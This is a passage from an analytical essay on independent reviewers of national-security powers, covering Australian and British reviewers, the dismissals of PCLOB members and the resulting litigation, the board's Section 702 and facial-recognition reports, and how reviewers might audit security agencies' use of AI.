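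The Australian government agreed to 19% of Blight's recommendations in full and to 29% at least in part. It accepted none of the three that set out his new warrant system, on which the others depended. The response to those three is a better guide than the percentages to whether the review improved supervision of police hacking.

Recommendations that are only partly accepted cause a similar problem. Judicial approval of warrants counts as a success for Anderson even though ministers kept their own role. It probably should count, because judges gained the power to stop a warrant. But the Australian government's agreement about legal advice also counts, even though the government did not promise to change anything. An evaluator therefore has to compare the reviewer's recommendations with the text of the law.

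Some changes that reviewers recommend would have happened anyway. Blight recommended that the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission lose its power to disrupt data, and the government agreed, but the government had already decided in November 2024, after a separate review, that disruption should be left to law enforcement agencies. Blight also recommended restricting hacking warrants to offences punishable by at least five years in prison. In 2019, a reviewer of intelligence law had recommended much the same limit for surveillance generally, so both reviewers could claim credit if Parliament adopts it.

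Acceptance rates also don't measure what a reviewer helps to prevent. In 2015 the Home Office showed Anderson a draft bill against extremism. He thought it was no doubt hoping for his public approval. The bill would have let the state impose restrictions on people for "extremist activity", a poorly defined term. Anderson sent officials a frank private letter and published 15 questions for members of Parliament to raise if the bill appeared. He later said the draft had alarmed him more than any other document he saw as reviewer. The government announced the bill in two successive legislative programmes but never published it, and eventually dropped it. Anderson claimed no particular credit, since others who saw the draft had probably objected too.

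A better record would follow each recommendation for several years. It would give the dates of the government's reply and of any change in the law, quote the new wording, and note who else had proposed the idea and what ministers had said about it beforehand. The strongest evidence of influence is a change that ministers opposed before the report and adopted after it. Reviewers can help by stating which recommendations matter most and which ones the government should adopt only together. Blight did this clearly, so readers of the Australian response can see what is missing.

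### Support for wider powers

A record of influence should also note whether each change gave the state more power or less. Relocation had sharply divided the government and the opposition, but it caused little controversy in Parliament after Anderson recommended it in 2014. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had consistently opposed the power, reluctantly accepted his judgement that the threat had changed enough to justify it.

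A critic could say that a secret report settled a question that Parliament should have debated in public. The power let ministers move people away from their homes without a criminal conviction. Most members of Parliament could not read the evidence for it and trusted Anderson, who had been asked to settle a dispute within the government.

Anderson's defenders could reply that relocation returned with a stricter test and a narrower definition. He had listened to people who had lived under the orders as well as to MI5 and the police. Without him, the coalition might have left TPIMs almost unused, or restored relocation on worse terms after another suspect absconded. The defenders seem to have the better case on the terms alone, but the critics are right about the secrecy, since an edited report would have let Parliament examine his reasoning before relying on it.

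Jonathan Hall's influence on legislation raises the same question. When the Home Office announced his successor in November 2026, it credited him with helping to shape youth diversion orders, a response to the growing number of young people in terrorism cases. It also said his recommendation had led to powers for the Home Secretary to designate organisations linked to hostile states, much as the government bans terrorist groups.

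The announcement was a farewell tribute, so it is weak evidence of how much Hall changed, but it does show what the department valued. Both examples added to the state's powers, and it mentioned no power that Hall had persuaded ministers to narrow. A reviewer who finds a real gap in the law ought to say so, and adding to the state's powers doesn't make either recommendation wrong. But someone else should carry out the first review of any power that a reviewer has proposed, since few people are good at finding fault with their own ideas.

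Recommendations to narrow a power can be politically riskier for a government. Blight spent 15 months reviewing Australia's legal definition of terrorism. In February 2026, after a terrorist attack at Bondi, he told a Senate committee that the law might not need to mention religious motives if it defined ideology broadly enough to include them. The opposition politician Andrew Wallace (2026), in *Dangerous proposal to remove religion from terrorism definition*, accused him of making it easier to dilute the definition.

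Blight kept the proposal in his final report in November. *Law Council lauds report on Criminal Code's 'terrorist act' definition* (So, 2026) quotes his assurance that the change would not limit prosecutions of people with religious motives. Blight also proposed tighter rules on when damage to property counts as terrorism. The Lowy Institute's *Defining terrorism, but what about the politics?* found his case for a more restrictive definition persuasive, and unusual in a field where claims about new threats normally serve to justify wider powers. Blight left office within days of the report's release, so he cannot press for an answer as INSLM.

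The government's response to Blight's report on espionage and foreign interference, which reached Parliament in July 2026, should show what it wants from its reviewer. Some of the 20 recommendations would widen the law. INSLM's *Call for stronger laws on transnational repression* describes a new offence of pressuring people to leave Australia on behalf of a foreign power, and higher penalties for serious crimes committed at a foreign power's direction. Other recommendations would narrow the law by keeping public interest journalism out of the espionage offences and repealing some offences that punish people for early preparations. Blight found one offence redundant because, after months of consultation, no agency could name anything that only that offence covered.

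The government had not replied when Blight spoke to LSJ Online in August. If it creates the new offences but only notes the protection for journalists, it can say it adopted several of his recommendations, even though the law will be further from the balance he proposed.

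## How reviewers are captured or disabled, and how to tell

Ministers who dislike a reviewer's findings can ignore them, as Australian ministers largely did over police hacking. They can also dismiss the reviewer, leave the post empty, cut the budget or appoint someone who already agrees with them. A reviewer can also gradually adopt the agencies' views without anyone planning it.

### Five ways to weaken a reviewer

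Dismissals, vacancies and underfunding usually disable an office rather than capture it. The office then publishes little or nothing, so outsiders can see that something is wrong. A captured office keeps publishing, but its reports serve the government or agencies it should be checking. The usual causes are friendly appointments and dependence on the agencies. Capture is harder to detect and probably does more harm, because ministers can quote a captured reviewer in court or in Parliament.

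Dismissal can also lead to capture if the reviewer is a board. Dismissing a lone reviewer silences the office, but if a government dismisses only its critics from a board, its supporters remain to speak in the board's name.

Vacancies often have innocent causes, as may have been true of the gap after Max Hill left as Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. But an empty post has the same effect whatever the cause, so an evaluator should count how many months it was vacant before asking why.

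A budget that falls while the reviewer's backlog grows is a better sign of underfunding than a low budget alone. In its *Congressional Budget Justifications*, PCLOB asked for $5 million for 2019, $3 million less than it had requested the year before. The board had money left over, partly because it had been short of members, and said it could operate fully on the smaller sum, so the lower request was not a sign of underfunding. But vacancies reduce spending, which may later make it harder for a board to justify its old budget.

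A friendly appointment is the hardest of these to prove, because the person appointed may be sincere. Choosing a reviewer with known opinions amounts to capture if the government could have predicted the reviewer's conclusions, but not if those opinions can still change.

Dependence on the agencies develops more slowly. IPCO withdrew a correct finding about Agent X because MI5 firmly denied it. That was one mistake, and IPCO went on to investigate MI5 thoroughly, so it would be unfair to call IPCO captured. A reviewer who regularly accepted assurances in place of documents would be captured, even if appointed independently.

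### PCLOB before the dismissals

The American board, PCLOB, has been through nearly all of this. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 was worried about how much power the government was gaining, so it recommended a board "within the executive branch" to watch over civil liberties, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) noted in its ruling on the dismissals. Congress rewrote the statute in 2007 to make the board more independent, but the new board took years to get going. Sharon Bradford Franklin, its first executive director and later its chair, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that at the start the board had almost no staff and "we barely had a website."

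The board lost its quorum of three early in 2017. With James Dempsey and Patricia Wald about to leave, their colleagues hurried to finish some classified work. According to The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017), they completed a study of the CIA and an assessment of President Obama's rules on handling personal information collected by intelligence agencies. One Republican member then kept the office going alone until 2018. The board lacked a quorum again from 2021 to 2022, this time with two members, both Democrats. The first shortage continued under a Republican president and the second under a Democrat, so neglect seems a better explanation than a plan to silence the board.

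In October 2024 PCLOB prepared for the next shortage of members by replacing three memos from 2017 and 2018 with *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024), which set out what the office could do without a quorum. Beth Williams, a Republican member, explained the rules at a conference the following February, when she was the only member left. According to Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025), she said she could continue existing projects and issue staff reports and her own reports, but could not start new projects.

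The new rules were a sensible response to vacancies. Williams pointed out that staff had produced recommendations on CIA activities during the 2021–22 shortage, and stopping such work whenever the Senate was slow to confirm a member would have been wasteful. But the rules treated every shortage alike, so a president who created one by dismissing members would still have a working office, run by whoever was left.

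### The dismissals and the lawsuit

In January 2025 the board had four members, three of them Democrats. On 21 January, the day after President Trump's inauguration, a White House personnel official emailed the Democrats and told them to resign within two days or lose their jobs. Franklin's term was due to end the following week, according to The Record's *Trump admin tells all Democrats on intelligence oversight board to resign*. The other two Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, refused to resign. Trump had nominated both in 2018.

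LeBlanc and Felten sued in February. In their complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, they alleged that the only purpose of the dismissals was to "deny the Board a quorum" and keep Congress and the public uninformed. The dismissal emails gave no cause. To win, the plaintiffs needed to show that the law limited the President's power to remove them, but they did not need to prove the motive.

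PCLOB's statute gives members fixed, staggered terms but doesn't mention removal. The plaintiffs argued that Congress showed it wanted to limit removal when, in 2007, it deleted wording under which members served at the President's "pleasure" (MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025)). The Justice Department answered that if Congress had wanted such an important restriction when it rewrote the whole statute, it would have written one explicitly rather than implied it (MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025)). Both readings are reasonable, since the deletion must have meant something, but Congress had often written explicit removal limits into other statutes and didn't do so here.

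On 21 May 2025, Judge Reggie Walton declared the dismissals of LeBlanc and Felten void and ordered the board to treat both men as members. According to the National Law Review, he reasoned that Congress must have intended to restrict the President's power to remove members of an expert board it had asked to oversee the government's counterterrorism work.

His order lasted less than six weeks before three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended it on 1 July while the government appealed (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). They thought the government would probably win because Congress must use very clear language to limit the President's power of removal, and the board's statute contained none. Courts had occasionally inferred a limit, but only for bodies that decide cases as a court does. PCLOB analyses government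 actions and gives advice, so its members had no such protection.

LeBlanc and Felten had also argued that without them the board would have no quorum and could not do the job Congress gave it. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had suspended similar orders despite hearing the same argument about other agencies. On 18 July the full appeals court declined to reconsider the suspension. That September the Democratic senator Ron Wyden led eleven members of Congress in a brief supporting the two men (Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Leads 11 Members of Congress Urging Appeals Court to Uphold Independence* (2025)). In October the judges put the appeal on hold because the Supreme Court had agreed to hear a much bigger case about the president's power to fire such officials (Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025)).

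### Trump v. Slaughter

That case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, whom President Trump had removed from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Unlike PCLOB's statute, the FTC's allowed the President to remove a commissioner only "for cause", meaning for reasons such as neglect of duty or misconduct. The Supreme Court had upheld that protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, and Congress designed many later agencies on the assumption that the decision was good law.

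On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled it by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. The Constitution gives executive power to one President, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the President, which requires that the President be able to remove them. The majority considered the FTC's work executive because it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor objected that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that the Framers had disagreed about it. The next day the justices refused to hear an appeal from a dismissed member of another board, which left her dismissal in place (Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*).

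The majority in *Slaughter* left some cases open by declining to define executive power fully. On the same day, the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the Fed's history. PCLOB makes no binding rules, decides no cases and cannot sue anyone. LeBlanc and Felten could therefore argue that advising and reporting are not executive power, and that *Slaughter* doesn't apply to them.

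Board members who challenge their removal must show both that the Constitution lets Congress protect members of an advisory board from removal and that Congress did so in a statute that never mentions removal. The board's modest powers support the constitutional argument but weaken the statutory one, because courts have inferred protection only for bodies that decide cases.

The appeal seems to have been still undecided in mid-November 2026, when Hannah James of the Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, urged the judges to protect the board (James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). A victory for LeBlanc and Felten would now achieve less than in 2025. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but Felten's ended in January 2025, and the statute let him stay for at most one more year. If LeBlanc returned, he and Williams would be the only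 members, one short of a quorum, unless the Senate had confirmed somebody else. The government could therefore lose the case and still have kept the board from taking formal decisions throughout the dispute.

The effects go beyond the United States, because the board helps to oversee the safeguards that allow European companies to send personal data to America. EPIC, an American privacy group, warned that without a functioning board nobody could check an important part of that arrangement, and that the arrangement might not survive. Foreign governments can also have a stake in a reviewer's independence, and a president may find them harder to ignore than the reviewer.

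### One member's report on Section 702

On 2 April 2026, when Williams was the board's only member, its office published a staff report on Section 702, the foreign surveillance law the board had first reviewed in 2014. The law was due to expire on 20 April unless Congress renewed it.

The main argument about Section 702 is over how it affects Americans. If a foreign target emails someone in Chicago, the agency collects that email too, and FBI staff can later search the collected messages for an American's name or phone number without going to a court. The FBI has admitted to improper searches for people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and people arrested at racial justice protests in 2020. In 2024 Congress renewed the law for two years and tightened the rules on these searches. CyberScoop's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB)* counts 56 changes in all.

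In PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), the staff wrote that the changes seemed to be working. They reported that 98.5% of the FBI's searches for Americans between April and November 2024 had followed the rules, and that the Justice Department now audited every such search. They also found that the programme remained very useful. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing contained information that the National Security Agency had obtained through it, up from 59% the year before.

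The FBI made 57,094 searches for Americans in 2023 and 7,413 in 2025, a fall of 87%. The staff took this as a sign that agents had stopped making unnecessary searches, but also raised a concern that agents were now making too few. Officials had told them that some agents found the paperwork burdensome, were tired of audits or feared that a mistake would hurt their careers. An agent who avoids a proper search for those reasons might miss a threat.

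The concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. It came from the government, whose staff have an interest in lighter rules, and the report's summary gives no example of a threat that the FBI missed in this way. The summary also compares 2025 with 2023, which hides a recent rise in searches. The FBI made 5,518 searches in 2024, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, and about a third more in 2025, so any fear of searching seems to have been fading.

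A reviewer could have tested the claim directly by taking a random sample of investigations in which agents were allowed to search but did not, and asking what a search would have found. Without that test, 7,413 might be too few, too many or about right.

Civil liberties groups rejected the report. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report", and Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union said it was the work of one member hostile to civil liberties. Wyden said that Williams was asking for more warrantless spying on Americans. That is unfair, because the staff wrote only about searches that would have been appropriate under the rules. Laperruque is right about the procedure, because no quorum of members had voted on the report, according to a footnote in it.

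The office's defence is that it followed its rules. A full board had adopted the sub-quorum policy in October 2024 and approved the project that December, the month before the dismissals. Professional staff wrote the report and gave Congress a longer classified version. *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, says the report left "little doubt" that the administration was carrying out the 2024 reforms in good faith.

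That goes too far, because the staff could rely on others for some of their findings. The court that supervises Section 702 wrote in March 2025 that the FBI seemed to be improving, and the Justice Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion that October. But on another contested point, how widely the government was using a new power to make companies help with surveillance, the summary says only that the government "has reported" keeping its promises to Congress. A reader who doubts the administration's good faith won't be reassured by its account of itself, particularly when it comes from a board whose other members the President had dismissed.

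### Capture or honest disagreement

The board had split over Section 702 long before the dismissals. In 2023 its three Democrats wanted a court to approve searches for Americans' communications, and its two Republicans, Williams among them, voted against the report. Congress sided with the Republicans on court approval when it renewed the law in 2024, although it added many other controls.

Williams's vote in 2023 is the best evidence that nobody had to put pressure on her in 2026. She took much the same side then, when a Democrat was president and Trump could not dismiss her. A reviewer who changes position without new evidence just after a new government arrives gives much more reason for suspicion than one who has been consistent. Williams had served in the Justice Department in the first Trump administration and may have brought her opinion with her, but that is different from adopting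 it to keep her job.

The staff's willingness to report awkward facts also counts in the report's favour. They disclosed that the FBI's "sensitive" searches, which involve people such as politicians, journalists and religious leaders, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. An office trying only to please the government could have left that figure out of the summary. They also noted that the FBI's computer systems still needed improvement.

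Other evidence is less favourable. The staff covered only what had changed since 2023, and no chapter of their report addresses whether a court should approve searches for information about Americans, the question that had split the board. Their most notable criticisms of the agencies were that the FBI might be searching too little and that officials might be using the data too little to check foreign travellers. A reviewer may honestly conclude that an agency is too cautious, but if every major criticism supports giving the agency more freedom, readers should ask whether anyone involved argued the other side.

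In 2023 readers could compare the reasoning of the majority and the minority, who had both seen the secret evidence. A Democrat who exaggerated the abuses or a Republican who exaggerated the benefits could expect a colleague to correct the exaggeration in print. In 2026 no other member had the access needed to write a dissent, so the 2026 report is weaker evidence than the 2023 report even if everything in it is true.

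Williams seems to have disagreed honestly with her former colleagues, but the board still deserves to be called captured. The President removed one side of a continuing argument, and the other side kept the board's name, staff and access to secrets. This didn't require anyone who remained to act in bad faith.

Better evidence could change this judgement. Drafts showing that officials had persuaded the staff to remove criticism would point to ordinary capture of the staff as well. A serious finding against the administration, published while Williams was the only member, would point the other way. The quickest test would be to restore some former members' clearances so they could read the classified version, and then publish their response.

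### The Prevent review and Arthur Porter

In Britain, a dispute over an appointment damaged a review before it began. In 2019 Parliament required an independent review of the Prevent programme. The government chose Lord Carlile, the former terrorism reviewer, to lead it. He had told the House of Lords that he might be somewhat biased in favour of Prevent because he had helped to shape it. A human rights group challenged the appointment in court, and he stepped down that December.

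His replacement, appointed in January 2021, was William Shawcross, a writer and former chair of the Charity Commission. In 2012 he had described Europe's relationship with Islam as one of the most terrifying problems of the future. Many Muslims already thought Prevent treated them as suspects. Amnesty International, Liberty and other groups said they would boycott the review, and hundreds of Muslim organisations later did the same.

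Shawcross reported in February 2023, about two and a half years after Parliament's original deadline. The government accepted all 34 of his recommendations. He criticised the Home Office, mainly for giving too little attention to Islamist extremism, but ministers at the time were happy to hear that. As with the 2026 report on Section 702, criticism alone was not a good test of independence.

This doesn't prove that Shawcross was wrong about Prevent, and the boycott made his report worse by keeping away people who could have told him about the programme's mistakes. But the government was free to choose its reviewer, and it twice chose someone whose views gave the programme's critics good reason to expect the result. If a review is meant to restore trust, ministers should find out before appointing a reviewer whether people who distrust the programme would talk to that person.

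Canada's Security Intelligence Review Committee, the predecessor of NSIRA, reviewed the work of CSIS, the domestic intelligence service. Its members were part-time, and the Prime Minister had to consult opposition leaders before appointing them but did not need their agreement. In 2008, Stephen Harper's government appointed Arthur Porter, a doctor who ran a large Montreal hospital group, to the committee, and in 2010 it made him chair.

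Porter resigned in November 2011 after the National Post reported on his business dealings. He had paid $200,000 to Ari Ben-Menashe, an international lobbyist, in connection with a plan to get Russian money for projects in Sierra Leone, where Porter was born. In 2013 the Quebec authorities charged him with fraud over a hospital construction contract worth about $1.3 billion. He was arrested in Panama, denied the charges and died there in 2015 without a trial.

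No public evidence shows that Porter leaked secrets or went easy on CSIS, so it would be wrong to say that the agency had captured him, but somebody could have. Anyone who learns of a reviewer's hidden debts or business partners can use them to put pressure on the reviewer, and intelligence agencies are skilled at uncovering such information. CSIS also carries out security screening for the Canadian government. When an agency helps to vet its own reviewer, another body should hold the vetting file.

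### Warning signs and safeguards

The table lists a safeguard for each warning sign and shows whether the United States could still adopt it for an executive-branch board like PCLOB.

| Warning sign | Safeguard | Possible in the US after *Slaughter*? |
|---|---|---|
| The government dismisses the reviewer, or only the members who disagree with it | Removal only for proven misconduct, with the legislature's consent | Consent to removal, no. A misconduct rule is very doubtful |
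| A seat stays empty for months | Early recruitment; the outgoing member stays until a successor arrives | Yes, but the President could probably dismiss the member who stays |
| The budget falls while the backlog grows | Funding for several years, set by the legislature | Yes |
| The government appoints a known supporter of the power under review | Outsiders choose the shortlist; the legislature must approve the choice | Senate approval, yes. A binding shortlist is doubtful |
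| A report appears when nobody in office could dissent | A clear label on the cover, and a published reply by cleared outsiders | Yes, if the executive grants the clearances |
| Important findings rest on the agency's word | Direct searches of records; a list of the claims nobody could check | Yes |
| Every criticism would give the agency more power | A cleared adviser whose job is to argue the other side | Yes |
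| The reviewer has undisclosed business interests | Published declarations and repeated vetting, with the file held outside the agency | Yes |

A limit on how many members can belong to one party, like the one in PCLOB's statute, doesn't ensure that both parties are represented, because a board with one Republican and four empty seats complies with it. The law would need to require the board to have members from both parties before it could issue a report with conclusions, while still letting staff publish facts and figures.

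The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* with quorum rules, or by requiring more than a simple majority for an agency's decisions. Those rules would restrain a president who wanted to use a regulator aggressively, because a regulator without enough votes can't act. But applied to a reviewer, they would help a president who wants less scrutiny, because the president can stop the board from acting by dismissing two or three members. Requiring more votes would also let the President's supporters on the board block a critical report.

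Congress could instead make dismissals more embarrassing by requiring the President to give notice and reasons. The President must already give Congress both 30 days before dismissing an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal department. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving this notice. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

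A stronger option is to move the reviewer out of the executive branch. Only Congress can remove the Comptroller General, who runs its audit office and serves a single 15-year term. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, but a reviewer who only investigates and reports would not need to. Such a reviewer would be much safer from dismissal than PCLOB's members were. But the reviewer would probably have worse access, because intelligence agencies could resist handing their most secret files to an official who works for Congress, and the President would have less reason to make them.

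## Reviewing security agencies' uses of AI

Anderson's team tested bulk powers partly by asking analysts why they had made particular decisions. This is harder if software has chosen which names an analyst sees. The analyst can explain why a name on the list looked suspicious but may not know how it got there, and there may be no written record of the reason.

### What AI changes for a reviewer

When a security agency uses AI, more people contribute to a decision. Suppose a border agency buys software that scores travellers by risk. A company trains the model, perhaps on data bought from someone else. An engineer at the agency sets the score that triggers an alert, and an officer at the airport decides whether to stop the traveller. If the officer stops an innocent person, any of them might have caused the mistake, and a reviewer who interviews only the officer will learn little about it.

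An AI system may change after it has been approved. Its supplier may send an update, or an engineer may lower the score needed to trigger an alert. A judge who approved a warrant for a set of data may have assumed that analysts would search it one name at a time. A new model could find patterns across all of it, and the agency would then know much more about the people in it without collecting any more data.

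In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, writes that secrecy already makes national security decisions a black box to the public and much of Congress. AI adds a second black box, because even the officials who use a model often cannot tell why it made a recommendation. Deeks expects this to make it harder to establish whether a decision was lawful, whether it was good, who was at fault if it went wrong, and how the government justifies it.

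Faiza Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, highlights practical examples from Deeks's book. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know that officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report, so they may not think to ask about it.

Deeks is right that the public can see into neither the agency nor its AI, but an independent reviewer with full access is in a better position. The reviewer can give a model thousands of cases with known answers and count its mistakes, which is hardly possible with a human analyst. For many purposes, that count matters more than an explanation of the model's internal workings. However, an error rate describes a group, so it cannot tell a person why the agency singled them out.

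### What Canada and Britain have started

The broadest review seems to be Canada's. In October 2025, NSIRA told ministers that it would examine how departments define, use and govern AI in their national security and intelligence work. It relied on its mandate to review anything done by the two main intelligence agencies, CSIS and CSE, as well as national security and intelligence activities in any federal department. NSIRA therefore also notified the federal police, the armed forces, the border and tax agencies, and the food inspection agency.

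NSIRA, which has a legal right to nearly all the files, wants its review to provide a baseline for later reviews and identify possible gaps or risks. The review was under way in January 2026. If it takes 16 months, the average for NSIRA's reviews in 2024–25, it will finish in early 2027.

The uses that Canadian agencies have disclosed differ greatly in how much harm a mistake could do. A Canadian Press article republished by FIPA, a privacy group, lists several. CSIS planned to try AI for transcribing recordings, translating documents and drafting text. CSE uses it to recognise malicious software, and the police use it to match faces in lawfully obtained evidence. The foreign ministry has a tool, Document Cracker, for searching large document collections. A poor summary wastes an analyst's time, but it could do more damage if the analyst never reads the original. A wrong face match could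 lead police to the wrong person. A review of all these uses at once will probably be shallow, but NSIRA has to know what exists before it can decide what to examine closely.

In Britain, IPCO's main concerns about AI are that it may let authorities investigate more people and may change how far they intrude on privacy, including that of people who are not under investigation (IPCO, 2025). According to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024*, IPCO is interested in ordinary commercial software with AI features as well as systems built for intelligence work. It also looks at AI that helps officials write applications for surveillance warrants. Its inspectors now ask about these uses on their visits, and IPCO has promised an update in its report on 2025.

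IPCO gets technical advice from its Technology Advisory Panel, which Anderson's Bulk Powers Review recommended creating. In 2024, panel members joined inspections at MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, both to advise and to learn how the agencies work. The following April, the panel published its *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), a list of questions to ask at each stage of a model's life, from the first idea to the use of its results. The questions are good, but they are neither IPCO policy nor the legal test for a warrant. When it announced the list, IPCO (2025) explained that the panel also cannot bind the judges who approve warrants.

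The aid is the only paper on AI listed on IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page, where IPCO warns that much of the panel's advice is too sensitive to release. Outsiders can therefore see the questions British inspectors might ask about AI, but not any agency's answers.

Britain's terrorism reviewer has also written about AI, but mostly about its use by terrorists rather than by the state. *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) considers seven kinds of harm that terrorists might do with generative AI. Hall thought chatbots that radicalise people were the hardest to deal with and suggested that the government consider a new offence based on race hatred. He also noted that questions were coming about whether police should use voice analysis or let AI infer people's emotions. The report is useful evidence about gaps in terrorism law, but it is not a review of how MI5 or the police use AI.

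### Facial recognition at American airports

The most detailed public findings come from PCLOB, the American board, although it had lost its quorum by the time it published them. It held a public forum on AI in 2024. In May 2025, after about seven years of work, its staff reported on the use of facial recognition by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports.

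Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of Congressional push for TSA biometrics reform* summarises the 125-page report. By early 2025 the TSA had more than 2,100 machines with facial recognition at over 250 airports. For most travellers who use them, the machines compare the traveller's face with the photograph on their identity document. A second, opt-in system compares each face with a gallery of people due to fly that day. The staff worried more about the gallery system because somebody could adapt it to track people elsewhere.

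The TSA said its systems were very accurate, citing tests by the standards agency NIST that showed false positive rates below 0.001%. A false positive means the machine matches a traveller to someone else's photograph. The tests also showed that the machines captured a usable image of more than 99% of faces across demographic groups. The staff accepted that accuracy had improved, but warned that travellers whom a machine wrongly rejects face delay and extra scrutiny, and that these errors could affect some groups more than others.

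A low error rate does not show that facial recognition makes flying safer. The TSA had not counted the impostors it caught or estimated how many got through, so the staff could not say how much the technology added to security. Anderson had found a similar gap in the British agencies' records. The TSA could fill its gap fairly cheaply by sending testers to checkpoints with other people's documents.

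The staff also found that travellers often did not know they could refuse a scan. A TSA officer had wrongly told Senator Jeff Merkley that refusing would cause delays. The TSA had not published a single, comprehensive assessment of the programme's effect on privacy. EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025) notes that the privacy chief at the TSA's parent department had not carried out a compliance review that the department's directive required.

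The staff recommended keeping the scans voluntary and introducing independent audits, limits on how long the TSA keeps data and a proper way to complain. They opposed any expansion unless the TSA first established that the benefits outweighed the added risks and the public had a chance to debate it. They did not ask for a halt, but the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, did so after collecting accounts from hundreds of travellers at 91 airports, according to Biometric Update's *Report calls for halt to TSA’s facial recognition experiment*. A reviewer can learn from such accounts what happens when an officer ignores the policy, which the TSA's documents will not reveal. The accounts cannot be used to estimate how common bad treatment is, because people who send complaints to a campaign group are not a random sample.

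Beth Williams was already PCLOB's only member when it released this report. The report criticised an agency in the current administration and did not simply ask for more surveillance, which is some evidence against treating everything PCLOB has published since she became its only member as the work of a captured agency.

### The FBI's search tools

The second staff report, PCLOB's *Use of Open Source Information by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2025), appeared that November. It covers information that the FBI finds online or buys for counterterrorism work, and the commercial tools that search it. Three of the tools carry greater privacy risks. Clearview AI searches a huge collection of photographs for matching faces. Babel Street and ZeroFox help the FBI search social media and other online sources.

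The staff sent the FBI several rounds of questions, read its internal policies and watched demonstrations of the tools. They confirmed that the FBI does not buy continuous or real-time location data. They also persuaded it to release large parts of its internal rules for the first time. But the FBI refused to publish the details of how it uses the three riskiest tools, though it described that information as unclassified. The staff put the details in a fuller version for the White House, the agencies and Congress.

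The public version contains no error rate for any tool and no formal recommendations. The staff concluded that the FBI had privacy safeguards at every stage, but also wrote that several of its policies were too new to judge whether they worked. The second statement deserves more weight. An appendix describes how the FBI "has successfully used" the three tools, but according to the appendix's introduction, none of the examples is based on a real case.

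Two details in the report show how AI and commercial data make review harder. The FBI uses a LexisNexis product called Accurint to look up people and businesses, but does not know exactly which databases Accurint searches, because LexisNexis treats that as a trade secret. The FBI also told the staff that it does not monitor every search its employees make with commercial tools. Instead, its supervisors look through case files every 30 to 90 days. The FBI argued that checking every search would force the companies to store the searches permanently, which would put more people's privacy at risk. That is a fair objection to a log held by a company, but the FBI could keep the log itself, though it would have to guard it carefully.

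Digital rights groups saw the report as evidence of a serious privacy problem, according to *AI tools central to FBI counterterrorism efforts, US privacy board says* (Swift and Dinzeo, 2025). The report shows that the FBI relies on tools whose contents it can't fully check, but the public version contains no figures on how often those tools lead agents to the wrong person.

### The steps of a review

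A reviewer should start with a complete inventory of the agency's AI systems, including trials and AI features in ordinary office software. Agencies' public lists are a useful start. According to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*, the US Justice Department listed 315 AI entries for 2025, 188 of them in active use, but said it had withheld some information. A reviewer with clearance should get the full list and compare it with contracts and software licences, since staff may have started using a tool without reporting it.

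For each system, the reviewer then asks which law allows the agency to collect the data and whether that law also allows the system to use it. A warrant to hold a database for searches may not permit an engineer to train a model on it. The reviewer can also ask, as the Technology Advisory Panel does, whether the system is a minor improvement or a step change in scale. If it is a step change, a legal opinion written for the old system is probably out of date.

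The reviewer next needs test results, including the data behind them. A company's figures may come from clear photographs taken in good light, while the agency has blurred images from a street camera. The reviewer should choose test cases from the agency's own work and keep them from the company, so that the company cannot tune the model to pass. The results should show both kinds of error, wrongly flagging someone and missing a real target, for different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. The agency may have no record of people's ethnicity, and collecting it for everyone would be intrusive. Testing a smaller group of volunteers could avoid that.

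Agencies often respond to concerns about errors by promising that a person checks every result, as CSIS has done. The reviewer should find out what the checker sees, how long each check takes and how often the checker overrules the system. If the checker almost never overrules it, the system may be excellent, or the checker may have stopped looking. The reviewer can test this by adding known mistakes to the checker's queue. The panel also asks whether results arrive too fast for anyone to inspect properly.

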